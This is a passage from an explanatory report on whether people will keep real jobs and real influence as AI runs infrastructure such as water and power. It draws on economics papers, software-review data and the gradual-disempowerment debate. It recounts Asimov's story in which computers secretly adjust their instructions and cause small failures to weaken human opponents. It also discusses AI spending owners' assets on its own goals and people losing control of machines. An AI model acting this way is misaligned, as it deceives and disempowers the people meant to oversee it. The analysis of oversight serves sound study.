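Even after the victims are compensated, somebody has to find out why the water failed and decide whether the utility should switch the same program back on. The NTSB spent 20 months investigating the Tempe crash, and much of what the public learned about Uber's software came from that investigation. Somebody also has to certify a system before it runs and withdraw permission if it proves dangerous, as California did in October 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise.

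Machines could do much of this work. METR's investigators already relied on AI agents to read transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face, and a program could check a utility's logs against the conditions of its licence every night. But a licence would offer little protection if the utility's own program could renew it. A separate program could decide on renewals, but somebody would then need the power to withdraw that program's permission. Unless people hold that power at some point in the chain, nobody can hold the network accountable to the public. Those people would not have to help run the pumps, and a small board might be enough.

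Filling a NERC-certified position is daily work because the grid runs day and night. But NERC's board could relax the rule requiring it, with FERC's approval, if operators persuaded both that leaving the position unstaffed was just as safe. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system whenever it is in use, but not that anyone watches it constantly, so one person might cover several systems and spend most of her day on other work. Following CISA's advice would create more regular tasks, such as comparing an AI's output with other sensors, reviewing logs and rehearsing a return to manual control, but a utility can ignore the advice.

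Certification can be daily work for an inspector even if each utility is rarely inspected. An agency that inspected each of 500 utilities once every two years would carry out about five inspections a week. Investigators may also be busy all year, with a different company's failure each time. A director can be answerable for a town's water every hour of the year, because being liable takes up none of her time.

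## How many people the remaining roles would employ

In 1900, about four in ten American workers farmed. Fewer than one in fifty do now, though farming is still essential. Supervising, inspecting and repairing an automated water system could also remain essential while employing very few people. The few who remain might still earn more than their predecessors did.

### Why the last human tasks might pay well

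In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that the parts of an economy that improve slowly tend to take up a growing share of spending. Suppose a town spends $90 on pumping water and $10 on having people inspect it. If automation cuts the cost of pumping to $9, inspection rises from a tenth of the bill to more than half, even though the inspectors do the same work as before. The town can't make up for a missed inspection by pumping more water, so it keeps paying for both.

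Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. (Francois was discussing this paper when he described the political work of managing machines.) In their model, the economy needs many tasks. Machines do the automated ones, and people do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so when one becomes cheaper, people buy only a little more of it and spend less on it overall. Output depends heavily on the scarcest tasks, which are the ones people still do.

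Let β be the share of tasks that machines do, *K* the amount of machinery and *L* the number of workers. In the model, the ratio of machine owners' income to workers' income also depends on how easily one task replaces another. If we assume, for convenience, that a 10 percent change in relative prices shifts relative quantities by about 5 percent, the ratio equals (β / (1 − β))² × *L* / *K*.

If machines do half the tasks and there are two units of machinery per worker, the formula gives workers two thirds of all income. If machines do 90 percent of tasks, workers' share falls to a fifth with 20 units of machinery per worker but stays at two thirds with 162 units. Automating more tasks moves income towards the owners of machinery, while adding cheap machinery moves it back towards workers, because the remaining human tasks become scarcer by comparison. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations,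 machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and workers still receive about two thirds of income even as the share of tasks left to them approaches zero.

This is encouraging about pay but is little evidence about jobs in infrastructure. In the model, a fixed number of workers all have jobs, so anyone whose task disappears moves to another, which might mean a pump operator becoming a nurse. People don't use ten times as much water when it becomes cheap, so a utility that automates pumping has no reason to hire more inspectors. Aghion and colleagues note that agriculture's share of both output and employment is falling towards zero.

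The argument also fails completely if machines take over the last task. Output in the model then depends only on machinery and technology, and workers therefore add nothing to it. A good wage at 99 percent automation does not guarantee one at 100 percent, so it matters a great deal whether some task will resist automation, and which one.

### What it costs to check a machine

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose that this task is verification. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any work people can.) They argue that automating a task gets cheaper quickly as computing power and knowledge grow, while verifying the result gets cheaper slowly because it depends on human time and experience.

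In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so doubling computing power halves the cost. The cost of verifying is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is how long the true result takes to appear, and *S* is the expert's experience. If a program changes a pump's speed, a gauge shows the effect within a minute, but if it chooses a new lining for the water mains, the town may wait ten years to learn whether the lining lasts. An experienced engineer may recognise a bad lining much sooner, but she costs more. If she has four times a novice's experience and earns twice the wage, verification costs half as much as it would with the novice. If she earns six times the wage, it costs 50% more.

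A company automates a task when a machine is cheaper than a worker, and it can afford to verify the task when doing so costs less than some budget. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that machines can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. If machines can affordably do 60 of a utility's 100 tasks and people can affordably verify 50, the gap is 10 percentage points.

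The gap can understate the problem, because the 50 tasks that people can verify may not all be among the 60 that machines can do. If only 30 tasks are in both groups, machines can do another 30 that cost too much to check. The overlap is a more useful measure than the gap. Catalini and colleagues call it the verifiable share, and in their model only machine work within it counts as productive.

Catalini and colleagues then combine this verified work with human steering and verification. With equal weights on the two, a hundredfold increase in verified work raises the total only tenfold if the human part stays the same. In their formula, people's limited capacity to verify slows growth without stopping it, unless the verifiable share shrinks towards zero. This is less strict than their description of that capacity as a cap on the value machines can create.

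In the model, a company can run the other 30 tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can be profitable for the company while harm builds up elsewhere. A program that chose the cheapest lining for every main would make a utility look efficient for years, and the town would pay for the failures later. Catalini and colleagues also doubt that using a second AI to check the first would solve the problem, since it may have the same blind spots.

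Expensive verification doesn't necessarily create many jobs. If checking a task costs more than a company will pay, the company hires nobody to do it. A long wait for a result doesn't necessarily add much work either, since an engineer might need only one afternoon to inspect a lining after ten years.

Verification is also a human task in the model partly by definition. Once a program can measure what a check looks for, such as whether software passes a test, Catalini and colleagues count the check as ordinary execution, which machines can take over. Human verification is whatever checking remains, so it could stay essential while shrinking to a few hours a week.

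### Where new experts would come from

Even a few hours of work a week require someone who knows what a sound water main looks like. Catalini and colleagues expect automation to reduce the supply of such people, which they call the "missing junior loop". In their equation, expertise grows when people combine education with practice, on real work or in simulations, and fades if nobody renews it. Junior staff used to get their practice from routine tasks. If machines do all of those tasks and nobody pays for simulations, no new expertise forms, however many courses people take.

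The decline would be easy to miss at first. If 4 percent of a country's water engineers retired each year and nobody replaced them, a third would be gone in ten years and half in 17. Utilities could run normally for most of that time and then find they had nobody to promote.

Some evidence suggests that companies are hiring fewer beginners. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues put the shortfall at 19 percent. In the earlier work, the decline was mainly in jobs where AI replaced people's tasks, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where it assisted them. This fits the theory, but it will take years to learn whether hiring fewer beginners now leads to too few experts later.

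Preventing a shortage of experts would also mean employing trainees. Suppose a utility needs ten experts, each of whom works for 30 years after ten years of training. It has to replace one every three years, so it needs three or four trainees at any time. Counting only the ten experts would underestimate its minimum staff by about a quarter.

Catalini and colleagues set out these relationships but don't estimate them from any real industry, so nobody can use the formulas to calculate how many verifiers a water utility will need in 2035. The model gives reasons to expect verification to become scarce relative to machine output, but it can't show how scarce or when.

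### If machines can do the checking too

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers, with machinery where necessary, can do any valuable work using a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so the economy can't keep expanding unless more of it is done or it becomes ever more valuable. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work and without the price of that work soaring. He suggests that bottleneck work might include producing energy, logistics and maintaining the economy's infrastructure. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging court cases.

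Restrepo proves that, on these assumptions, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that at first only people repaired power lines. The number of people is limited, so as the economy grew, repairs would hold everything else back and each additional repair would become more valuable. At some point, it would be worth using computing power for repairs. People could still repair lines alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on people doing so.

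Under his division, therefore, most of the infrastructure roles in this report would not stay exclusively human. Supplementary work, such as running hotels, may stay entirely with people because society has better uses for its computers.

Wages in this world depend on how much computing power a person's work saves. Suppose replacing a control-room operator for a year takes 1,000 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $50 of output elsewhere. An employer would pay her up to $50,000, since the machine would cost the same. If better software did her job with 500 units, her maximum pay would fall to $25,000. Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop, so pay levels off above zero. Workers in the supplementary jobs left to people earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise machines would do those jobs too.

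Total income keeps growing with computing power, so workers' share of it shrinks even if nobody's pay falls. If human labour is equivalent to a million units of computing power and computers supply another million, workers earn about half of all income. Once computers supply 99 million, workers earn 1 percent.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and living as they do now. But he admits that this proof fails if the zone has to compete with the rest of the economy for another scarce resource, such as land or energy. The result also applies to workers as a group, so an individual operator could still end up much poorer.

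Catalini and colleagues reply that people would still be needed, because somebody has to verify what the machines do. But Restrepo's assumption covers all valuable work, presumably including verification, since he lists decision-making among the possible bottlenecks. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a machine could ever check work well enough to replace a person. If it could, people would keep the role only for reasons other than accuracy. For example, a town might insist that a human board license its water program because the board answers to voters. Restrepo's model doesn't account for such reasons, because it describes a competitive market that uses whatever produces most.

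His model doesn't predict unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it. It also doesn't predict how many people would work in a control room, since an operator who could earn more in a hotel would go there.

### Would controlling AI become the main human job?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower and less drastic change. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they treat AI as comparable to earlier general-purpose technologies and expect its main effects to take decades. In slides for a talk based on the essay, Narayanan answers the question about labour with "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." "AI is Not Normal Technology", a critical response, summarises their view as being that people and organisations will keep control of AI, and that controlling it will take up a growing share of people's work.

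The history of factory work partly supports their prediction. Machines took over most of the lifting and shaping, and many of the remaining workers now set up, watch and adjust the machines. Similarly, the operator's job of following the five-minute power dispatch hardly existed when people turned the valves themselves.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle, people could move to work that needed their brains. If machines take over that work too, it is hard to see what people would move to. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people would control the machines, but that is also brain work, so their forecast depends on AI staying worse than people at it. They exclude "superintelligent" AI because they find the usual concept incoherent, so their forecast doesn't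 cover the world that Restrepo describes.

Their claim is also about the proportion of jobs that involve controlling machines, which can rise even as the number of those jobs falls. Suppose a utility has 100 employees, ten of whom control machines. After automation it has ten employees, nine of whom control machines. The proportion has risen from 10 to 90 percent, as predicted, but the utility has lost 90 jobs, including one in control.

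### Evidence from software companies

Software is a good place to look for a shift towards control, because AI already writes much of the code and many companies have a colleague check each change before accepting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes.

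Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company closed the gap mostly by automating reviews. Between early 2025 and the end of the period, the share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The total number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

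People did more reviewing in total, though. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, but there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, so the number with comments rose by two thirds. Most of this increase came from having more reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

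These results only partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The total and the average per developer imply that the number of active developers also grew by about half, so reviewers didn't become a noticeably larger part of the workforce. Managers, whose job was already to supervise, increased their own code output more than any other group after adopting AI. But a developer who tells an AI what to write and decides whether to submit the result is also controlling a machine. The figures count pull requests and don't measure how people divided their day, so they could miss most of the shift towards control if it happened within the jobs of the developers who submit code.

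Catalini and colleagues' warning fits the evidence better. Machine output grew faster than people's capacity to check it, and the company let more of that output through unchecked. The predicted harm hasn't appeared so far. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written code wasn't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But He and colleagues caution that such measures miss problems that take longer to surface, the kind Catalini and colleagues worry about most. A software company can also undo a bad change in minutes, whereas a utility that finds a fault in its new water mains has to dig them up.

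The AI company Anthropic reports a similar bottleneck. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI's part in the company's research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the company's new bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can go. If review takes a fifth of the time to produce a program and everything else becomes instantaneous, the work goes only five times faster. To speed it up further, a company has to hire more reviewers, help them work faster or review less.

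Anthropic doesn't seem to expect most companies to hire more people for the remaining roles. In one of its scenarios, people keep control over the direction of the work, but a company of 100 does what would once have taken 10,000 or even 100,000 people.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and has a commercial interest in showing what they can do. The figure also doesn't measure how many people Anthropic needed. If its staff led 99 projects in both months, Claude would have reached 26 percent in August by leading 35 others, and people would have had to supervise those as well as lead their own.

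### One supervisor for 43 machines

The number of supervisors depends on how fast the number of machines grows compared with the number each person can cover. Waymo has one remote agent on duty for about every 43 cars. If coverage doubled every two years from that level, one person could handle 86 machines after two years and 1,376 after ten. The doubling time is an assumption, though Waymo reports that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to.

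The table compares a fleet that stays at 3,000 machines with one that also doubles every two years, rounding up to whole people.

| Years from now | Machines per supervisor | On duty, fixed fleet of 3,000 | Size of growing fleet | On duty, growing fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 70 | 3,000 | 70 |
| 2 | 86 | 35 | 6,000 | 70 |
| 4 | 172 | 18 | 12,000 | 70 |
| 6 | 344 | 9 | 24,000 | 70 |
| 8 | 688 | 5 | 48,000 | 70 |
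| 10 | 1,376 | 3 | 96,000 | 70 |

If covering one post around the clock takes five employees, the company with the fixed fleet drops from 350 supervisors to 15, while the growing one still has 350. Employment would rise only if the fleet grew faster than the number of machines each person can supervise. Even a fleet that doubled every four years, reaching about 17,000 machines, would need 13 people on duty after ten years.

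Robotaxis could plausibly fit the growing-fleet case for a while, since 96,000 cars would still be a tiny part of American traffic. A town's water system is closer to the fixed-fleet case. The utility with forty controllers needs one person on duty at today's ratio, and after ten years that person could cover 34 such towns. Power grids are harder to classify, because the number of batteries and other small devices connected to them could grow very quickly even if electricity use barely rises.

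A very small crew would also be less dependable than the table suggests. In the earlier example of an ordinary day, 25 of the 70 agents were busy on average, and requests would almost never bunch together by chance enough to occupy them all. If requests fell to a thirty-second of that level, fewer than one agent would be busy on average, but chance bunching would still occupy all three agents on duty about 4 or 5 percent of the time. With five on duty, that would fall to about a tenth of 1 percent. The company would therefore have good reason to employ more people than the ratio implies, even without planning for a blackout.

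Other roles don't depend on the number of machines in the same way. The number of repair crews depends mostly on how many pipes break and how long each takes to mend, so a utility with hardly any supervisors might still employ dozens of people to dig, as long as robots dig worse or cost more. The political work that Francois describes grows with the number of citizens who take part.

The law could also set a minimum number of staff that has little to do with workload. Staffing one desk around the clock takes five people. If the law required each of the 34 towns to staff its own desk, they would need 170 people, 165 more than if they all shared one.

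## Whether the remaining roles would carry real influence

A law that made 34 towns staff their own control desks would create 170 jobs, but it wouldn't give the people at those desks anything to decide. A role carries influence if the outcome would change when the person holding it decides differently, and is nominal otherwise.

### Testing a role

Suppose a worker at the water utility must approve the managing program's pumping plan each morning, and she has approved all 1,000 so far. Her record doesn't show that her role is nominal, because her influence depends on what would have happened if she had refused. She has influence she hasn't needed to use if refusing on any morning would have changed how the pumps ran, but she has none if the program would have kept sending her nearly the same plan until she gave in.

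The utility could test this by having her refuse 20 plans, picked at random, and comparing what the pumps did on those days with what the refused plans had called for. If the pumps did what the plan called for on 18 of the 20 days anyway, her refusal changes what they do about one time in ten.

A worker has influence only if she can move the outcome towards what she wants, not merely change it. She has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, and she needs real alternatives. If all three plans the program offers would drain the same reservoir, she is only choosing the details.

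When many people share a role, the test for real influence applies to them as a group. One vote almost never changes an election, but voters together have real influence because the result would differ if enough of them voted the other way.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places influence on a scale from 0 to 1, based on people's practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By that standard, a worker who can refuse a plan but can't get the program's instructions changed has some influence, but not much.

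### Asimov's coordinators

Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict" is set in a world where people hold all the top posts but machines decide what happens. Computers called the Machines plan the economy in each of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley is World Co-ordinator, each region has a human vice-co-ordinator, and human executives run the factories on the Machines' advice. Byerley is worried about small problems, such as a steel company producing 20,000 tons too much and a canal in Mexico running two months behind schedule. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine group are ignoring the Machines' instructions.

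Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him that disobedience makes no difference, because the Machines adjust their next instructions to allow for an executive's past disobedience. If an executive always makes 10 percent more steel than he is told to, and the region needs 110 tons, the Machine tells him to make 100. Calvin concludes that the Machines cause the small failures deliberately, to weaken their opponents while doing little harm to anyone else. They do this because they have worked out that humanity is better off with the Machines in charge.

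The story exposes a weakness in the test. If the executive obeyed just once, without warning, the region would get 100 tons instead of 110, so his decision seems to matter. But if he obeyed from then on, the Machine would start to call for 110, so the region would still get 110. The test therefore has to cover what would happen if a person permanently changed how they make decisions.

In Asimov's story, Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic and social forces that nobody understood had always determined that future. Asimov's Machines are competent and mean well, so readers can ask whether they would mind losing influence even if it caused no other harm.

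### What experts expected in 2022

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Pew Research Center and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center asked experts whether, by 2035, designers would make AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of those who responded, 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes.

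The organisers call this a nonscientific canvassing. Pew Research Center emailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, and 540 responded, or about one in twenty. Because these people chose to answer, we can't infer from the split what experts in general thought. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, and the majority would be clear. The question also concerned how designers would build systems for everyday decisions, not who would run a power grid.

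In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future predicted that people would most often believe, wrongly, that they were in control. They would choose freely from a list, but the software would have left out any option its designers considered obviously wrong or couldn't easily code. He thought the loss would be minor as long as people could choose something that wasn't on the list.

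Elon University canvassed about 300 experts on a related question in 2025. More of them expected AI to weaken people's sense of agency by 2035 than to strengthen it.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Asimov's Machines took control on purpose, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no machine tried to take it.

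Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though not always or automatically. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on human work and thought may matter more, though it is less visible. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

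Infrastructure workers have sometimes used this kind of influence to dramatic effect. In May 1974, loyalists in Northern Ireland called a strike against a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Power station workers cut the electricity supply, and the government collapsed after two weeks. No law gave those workers a say in who governed, and many people thought they used their power badly, but the outcome would clearly have differed if they had stayed at work.

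The next premise is that AI removes the need for people, because it could replace human thinking almost everywhere. People would then lose their wages, and with them the spending that guides what companies produce. Governments would tax AI companies' profits instead of workers' pay, and they could use machines in place of police and soldiers, who might have refused an order. In culture, ideas have always needed human followers to spread, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if machines could spread ideas among themselves.

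AI would also be better at acting on harmful incentives that already exist. Suppose a water company saves money by neglecting the pipes in districts where people rarely complain. A human manager might know of two such districts, while a program could find all of them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. A company that gains economic power can spend it on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to help can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who can no longer earn a living, people will depend on a government that no longer depends on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) complains that critics keep relying on another system to solve the problem. When he raises the economy, they say the state will redistribute the money, and when he raises the state, they say culture and democratic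 institutions will restrain it. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but all three systems would be losing the same support at once.

This argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. That can't be the whole explanation, because slave economies depended on enslaved people's labour and gave them no say. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, argues that the argument also assumes institutions now serve people well enough for people to correct them, so misjudging how well they serve people would affect every conclusion that follows. If a water company already ignores its customers, automating it will take little influence away from them.

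### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because machines outbid them for land, energy and materials, or because markets stop maintaining the infrastructure people rely on.

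Suppose a town's residents pay $8 million of their water utility's $10 million annual income. Twenty years later they pay $16 million, but data centres have moved in and pay another $384 million. The residents' share has fallen from 80 percent to 4, even though they spend twice as much and their taps work as well as before. When the utility decides where to build its next reservoir, the data centres' needs will probably come first. This disempowerment is relative, but it would become absolute if the data centres bid up the price of water until residents couldn't afford it, or if the utility stopped repairing the pipes to people's homes because the repairs were no longer profitable.

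Losing most of their influence wouldn't necessarily mean that residents lost their household water. They might still have enough influence to win one rule that guarantees it, and such a rule would be cheap for a utility with $400 million a year. They would have to win the rule while their votes still had some effect, and keep it afterwards.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend less than others on their people's work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to show what a government funded by AI profits might look like. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

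*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, repeats the comparison but overstates it when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Venezuela has suffered terrible poverty, but the Saudi and Omani governments have used oil money to pay for their citizens' health care and schooling. Those two countries look more like cases of relative disempowerment, since their citizens live fairly well but can't vote their rulers out.

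Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it remains one. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway's experience suggests that people should secure their rights before the new income arrives. But even an oil state needs people to staff its army, ministries and ports, so a government that could automate all of that work would be harder to restrain than any that has existed.

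Kuwait shows what jobs can look like when a government doesn't depend on the work. Most Kuwaiti citizens with jobs work for the state, which uses public employment partly to share out the oil money. A government that lived on AI profits could similarly pay thousands of people to sit in control rooms. They would have an income and somewhere to go each day, but the jobs would be a benefit that the government could withdraw. Kuwait's foreign workers do much of its essential labour and outnumber its citizens, but they can't vote there.

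### Competition and human managers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why organisations might remove people from decisions even if nobody wants them to. A company whose managers consult each other for a day loses business to one whose software decides in a second. Once software sets the pace, companies need more software to keep up. They hand over emails first, then whole projects, departments and supply chains. By the time anyone objects, people have lost the skill to take over, and switching the machines off would do too much harm.

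How quickly this happens depends on how large the advantage is. Suppose two delivery companies start out the same size, and only one keeps human managers. If that company grows by 8 percent a year and its rival by 10 percent, the company with human managers will still have 41 percent of their combined business after 20 years. If the rival grows by 30 percent a year instead, the company with human managers will have about 2 percent. Customers or legislators would have time to react if the advantage were small, but might not if it were large.

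Competition is also weaker in much of infrastructure than in delivery. A town's water utility, for example, has no rival. Where companies do compete, a rule requiring all of them to keep people removes the disadvantage of doing so. American grid operators all have to staff positions with certified operators, so none falls behind its neighbours by complying. But a national rule can't bind foreign competitors, so the argument that competition will push people out is most convincing for armies and for industries that trade across borders.

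Even roles reserved for people can lose their influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that regard human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. They delegate more decisions to machines, so people get less practice and become less able to challenge the machines, which makes further delegation look reasonable. Eventually people still have votes and formal authority but no power.

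The change may begin while people are still working alongside machines. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such a team wins because it is faster, its work may spread even when it reflects human values less well than the work of people alone. The people on the team would still have jobs and might sign every document.

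### Ownership, votes and the king

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes, the AI researcher Tom Davidson objects that people who don't work can still own things. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, the income goes to their owners, who are people. If machines do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent and give people the money. Davidson accepts that a small group might end up with nearly all the power, but he doesn't see how that group would then lose it unless the machines' goals differed from their owners'. He guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

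In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit answered that property and taxes are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, added that people who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension might.

Kulveit also doubted that formal power would keep producing real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, descends from medieval officials who collected customs for the king. That king could set the rates and spend the proceeds, but the present king can do neither. He has to approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708, and Parliament would almost certainly get its way if one did. His role in making law therefore fails the test, although he is rich and well treated.

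A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power gradually or without noticing. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. This is a good objection to using kings as evidence for a quiet loss of control, but the monarchy still shows that a role can survive for centuries after losing its influence, and that its holder can live comfortably.

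Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that Britain's landowning aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out far wealthier, so owning capital may not protect people during rapid growth. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that hardly anyone regrets the aristocracy's decline, and asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might also be good. The comparison is less comforting for humanity as a whole, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, who went on to run the country for people's benefit.

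The economist Tyler Cowen is less worried. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, much as Calvin does in Asimov's story. He expects many people to own AI and sees no reason why AI systems would collude against humanity, since Chinese and American systems would hardly cooperate. He adds that any individual would already be helpless if everyone else united against them, yet this almost never happens. But Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion. They think separate companies and governments would each stop relying on people for their own reasons. A householder may be safe today partly because her utility company needs thousands of others like her, and that protection would weaken for all of them at once.

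It may not matter much to that householder whether Davidson or Kulveit is right. If a few owners keep control of the machines and she has no vote that binds them, she has no more say over her water than if nobody were in control.

### Machines and laws that act for people

Giving decisions to machines might help people get what they want. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that research since 1954 has found statistical predictions more accurate than human judgement in some fields, so he favours handing over more decisions. He also fears that competition could push this so far that people no longer take part in the decisions at all. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that shared people's goals and was wiser than they were.

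*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that AI systems could represent people in public debates and lawmaking that they have no time to follow. A resident's AI system could read all 40 rule changes her town considers each year, object to the two that affect her and tell her why. She would have more influence than she does now, provided the system worked for her and the town had to respond to its objections.

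Kulveit's main doubt is about whom such machines would serve. In his reply to Davidson, he says that if a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its officials will end up approving whatever the systems propose, while if the systems serve the president personally, the republic will become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. Fisher's idea of giving legislatures and courts their own AI could avoid both outcomes by dividing control of the machines, roughly as constitutions divide power now.

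Law could also protect people's roles directly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* expects law to become a key way to keep people involved in important decisions when competition creates pressure to replace them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that this protection becomes circular once AI helps to write, interpret and enforce the law that is supposed to restrain it. A requirement to keep a human regulator would offer little protection if software wrote the regulations, judged whether companies met them and briefed the regulator on the results.

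Legal ownership has a similar weakness. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies that AI would run for human owners. An owner whose company did well might rationally let the AI spend some of the company's assets on the AI's own goals, as a kind of salary. The paper concludes that some forms of disempowerment require a political remedy.

### Supervisors and regulators who can say no

Companies have their own reason to keep people where mistakes are expensive. In Pew Research Center's collection, the computer scientist Raymond Perrault wrote that human control matters more as the risk of a wrong decision and its consequences grow. A utility that keeps supervisors to prevent costly failures has to give them real influence over outcomes, but a nominal role is enough if it only wants someone to take the blame.

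Regulators already have real influence when they withdraw permission from automated systems. Waymo's cars left California's freeways, and Cruise's driverless cars left the state's roads. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after automatic software had pushed two of the planes into dives that killed 346 people. The aircraft didn't carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020. Boeing was one of the world's most powerful manufacturers and lost billions of dollars, but it couldn't override the decision.

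But in all these cases, people could travel some other way. A regulator could hardly threaten to withdraw permission from the only program that could run a town's water.

A town's water regulator could keep her influence without keeping a crew that can run everything by hand. The town could license two programs from different suppliers, have each run half the network, and require each to be able to take over the other half. The regulator could then remove one without interrupting the water supply, as long as the two didn't share the same fault. Her decision would change which program ran the water, even if no person could do the work of either.
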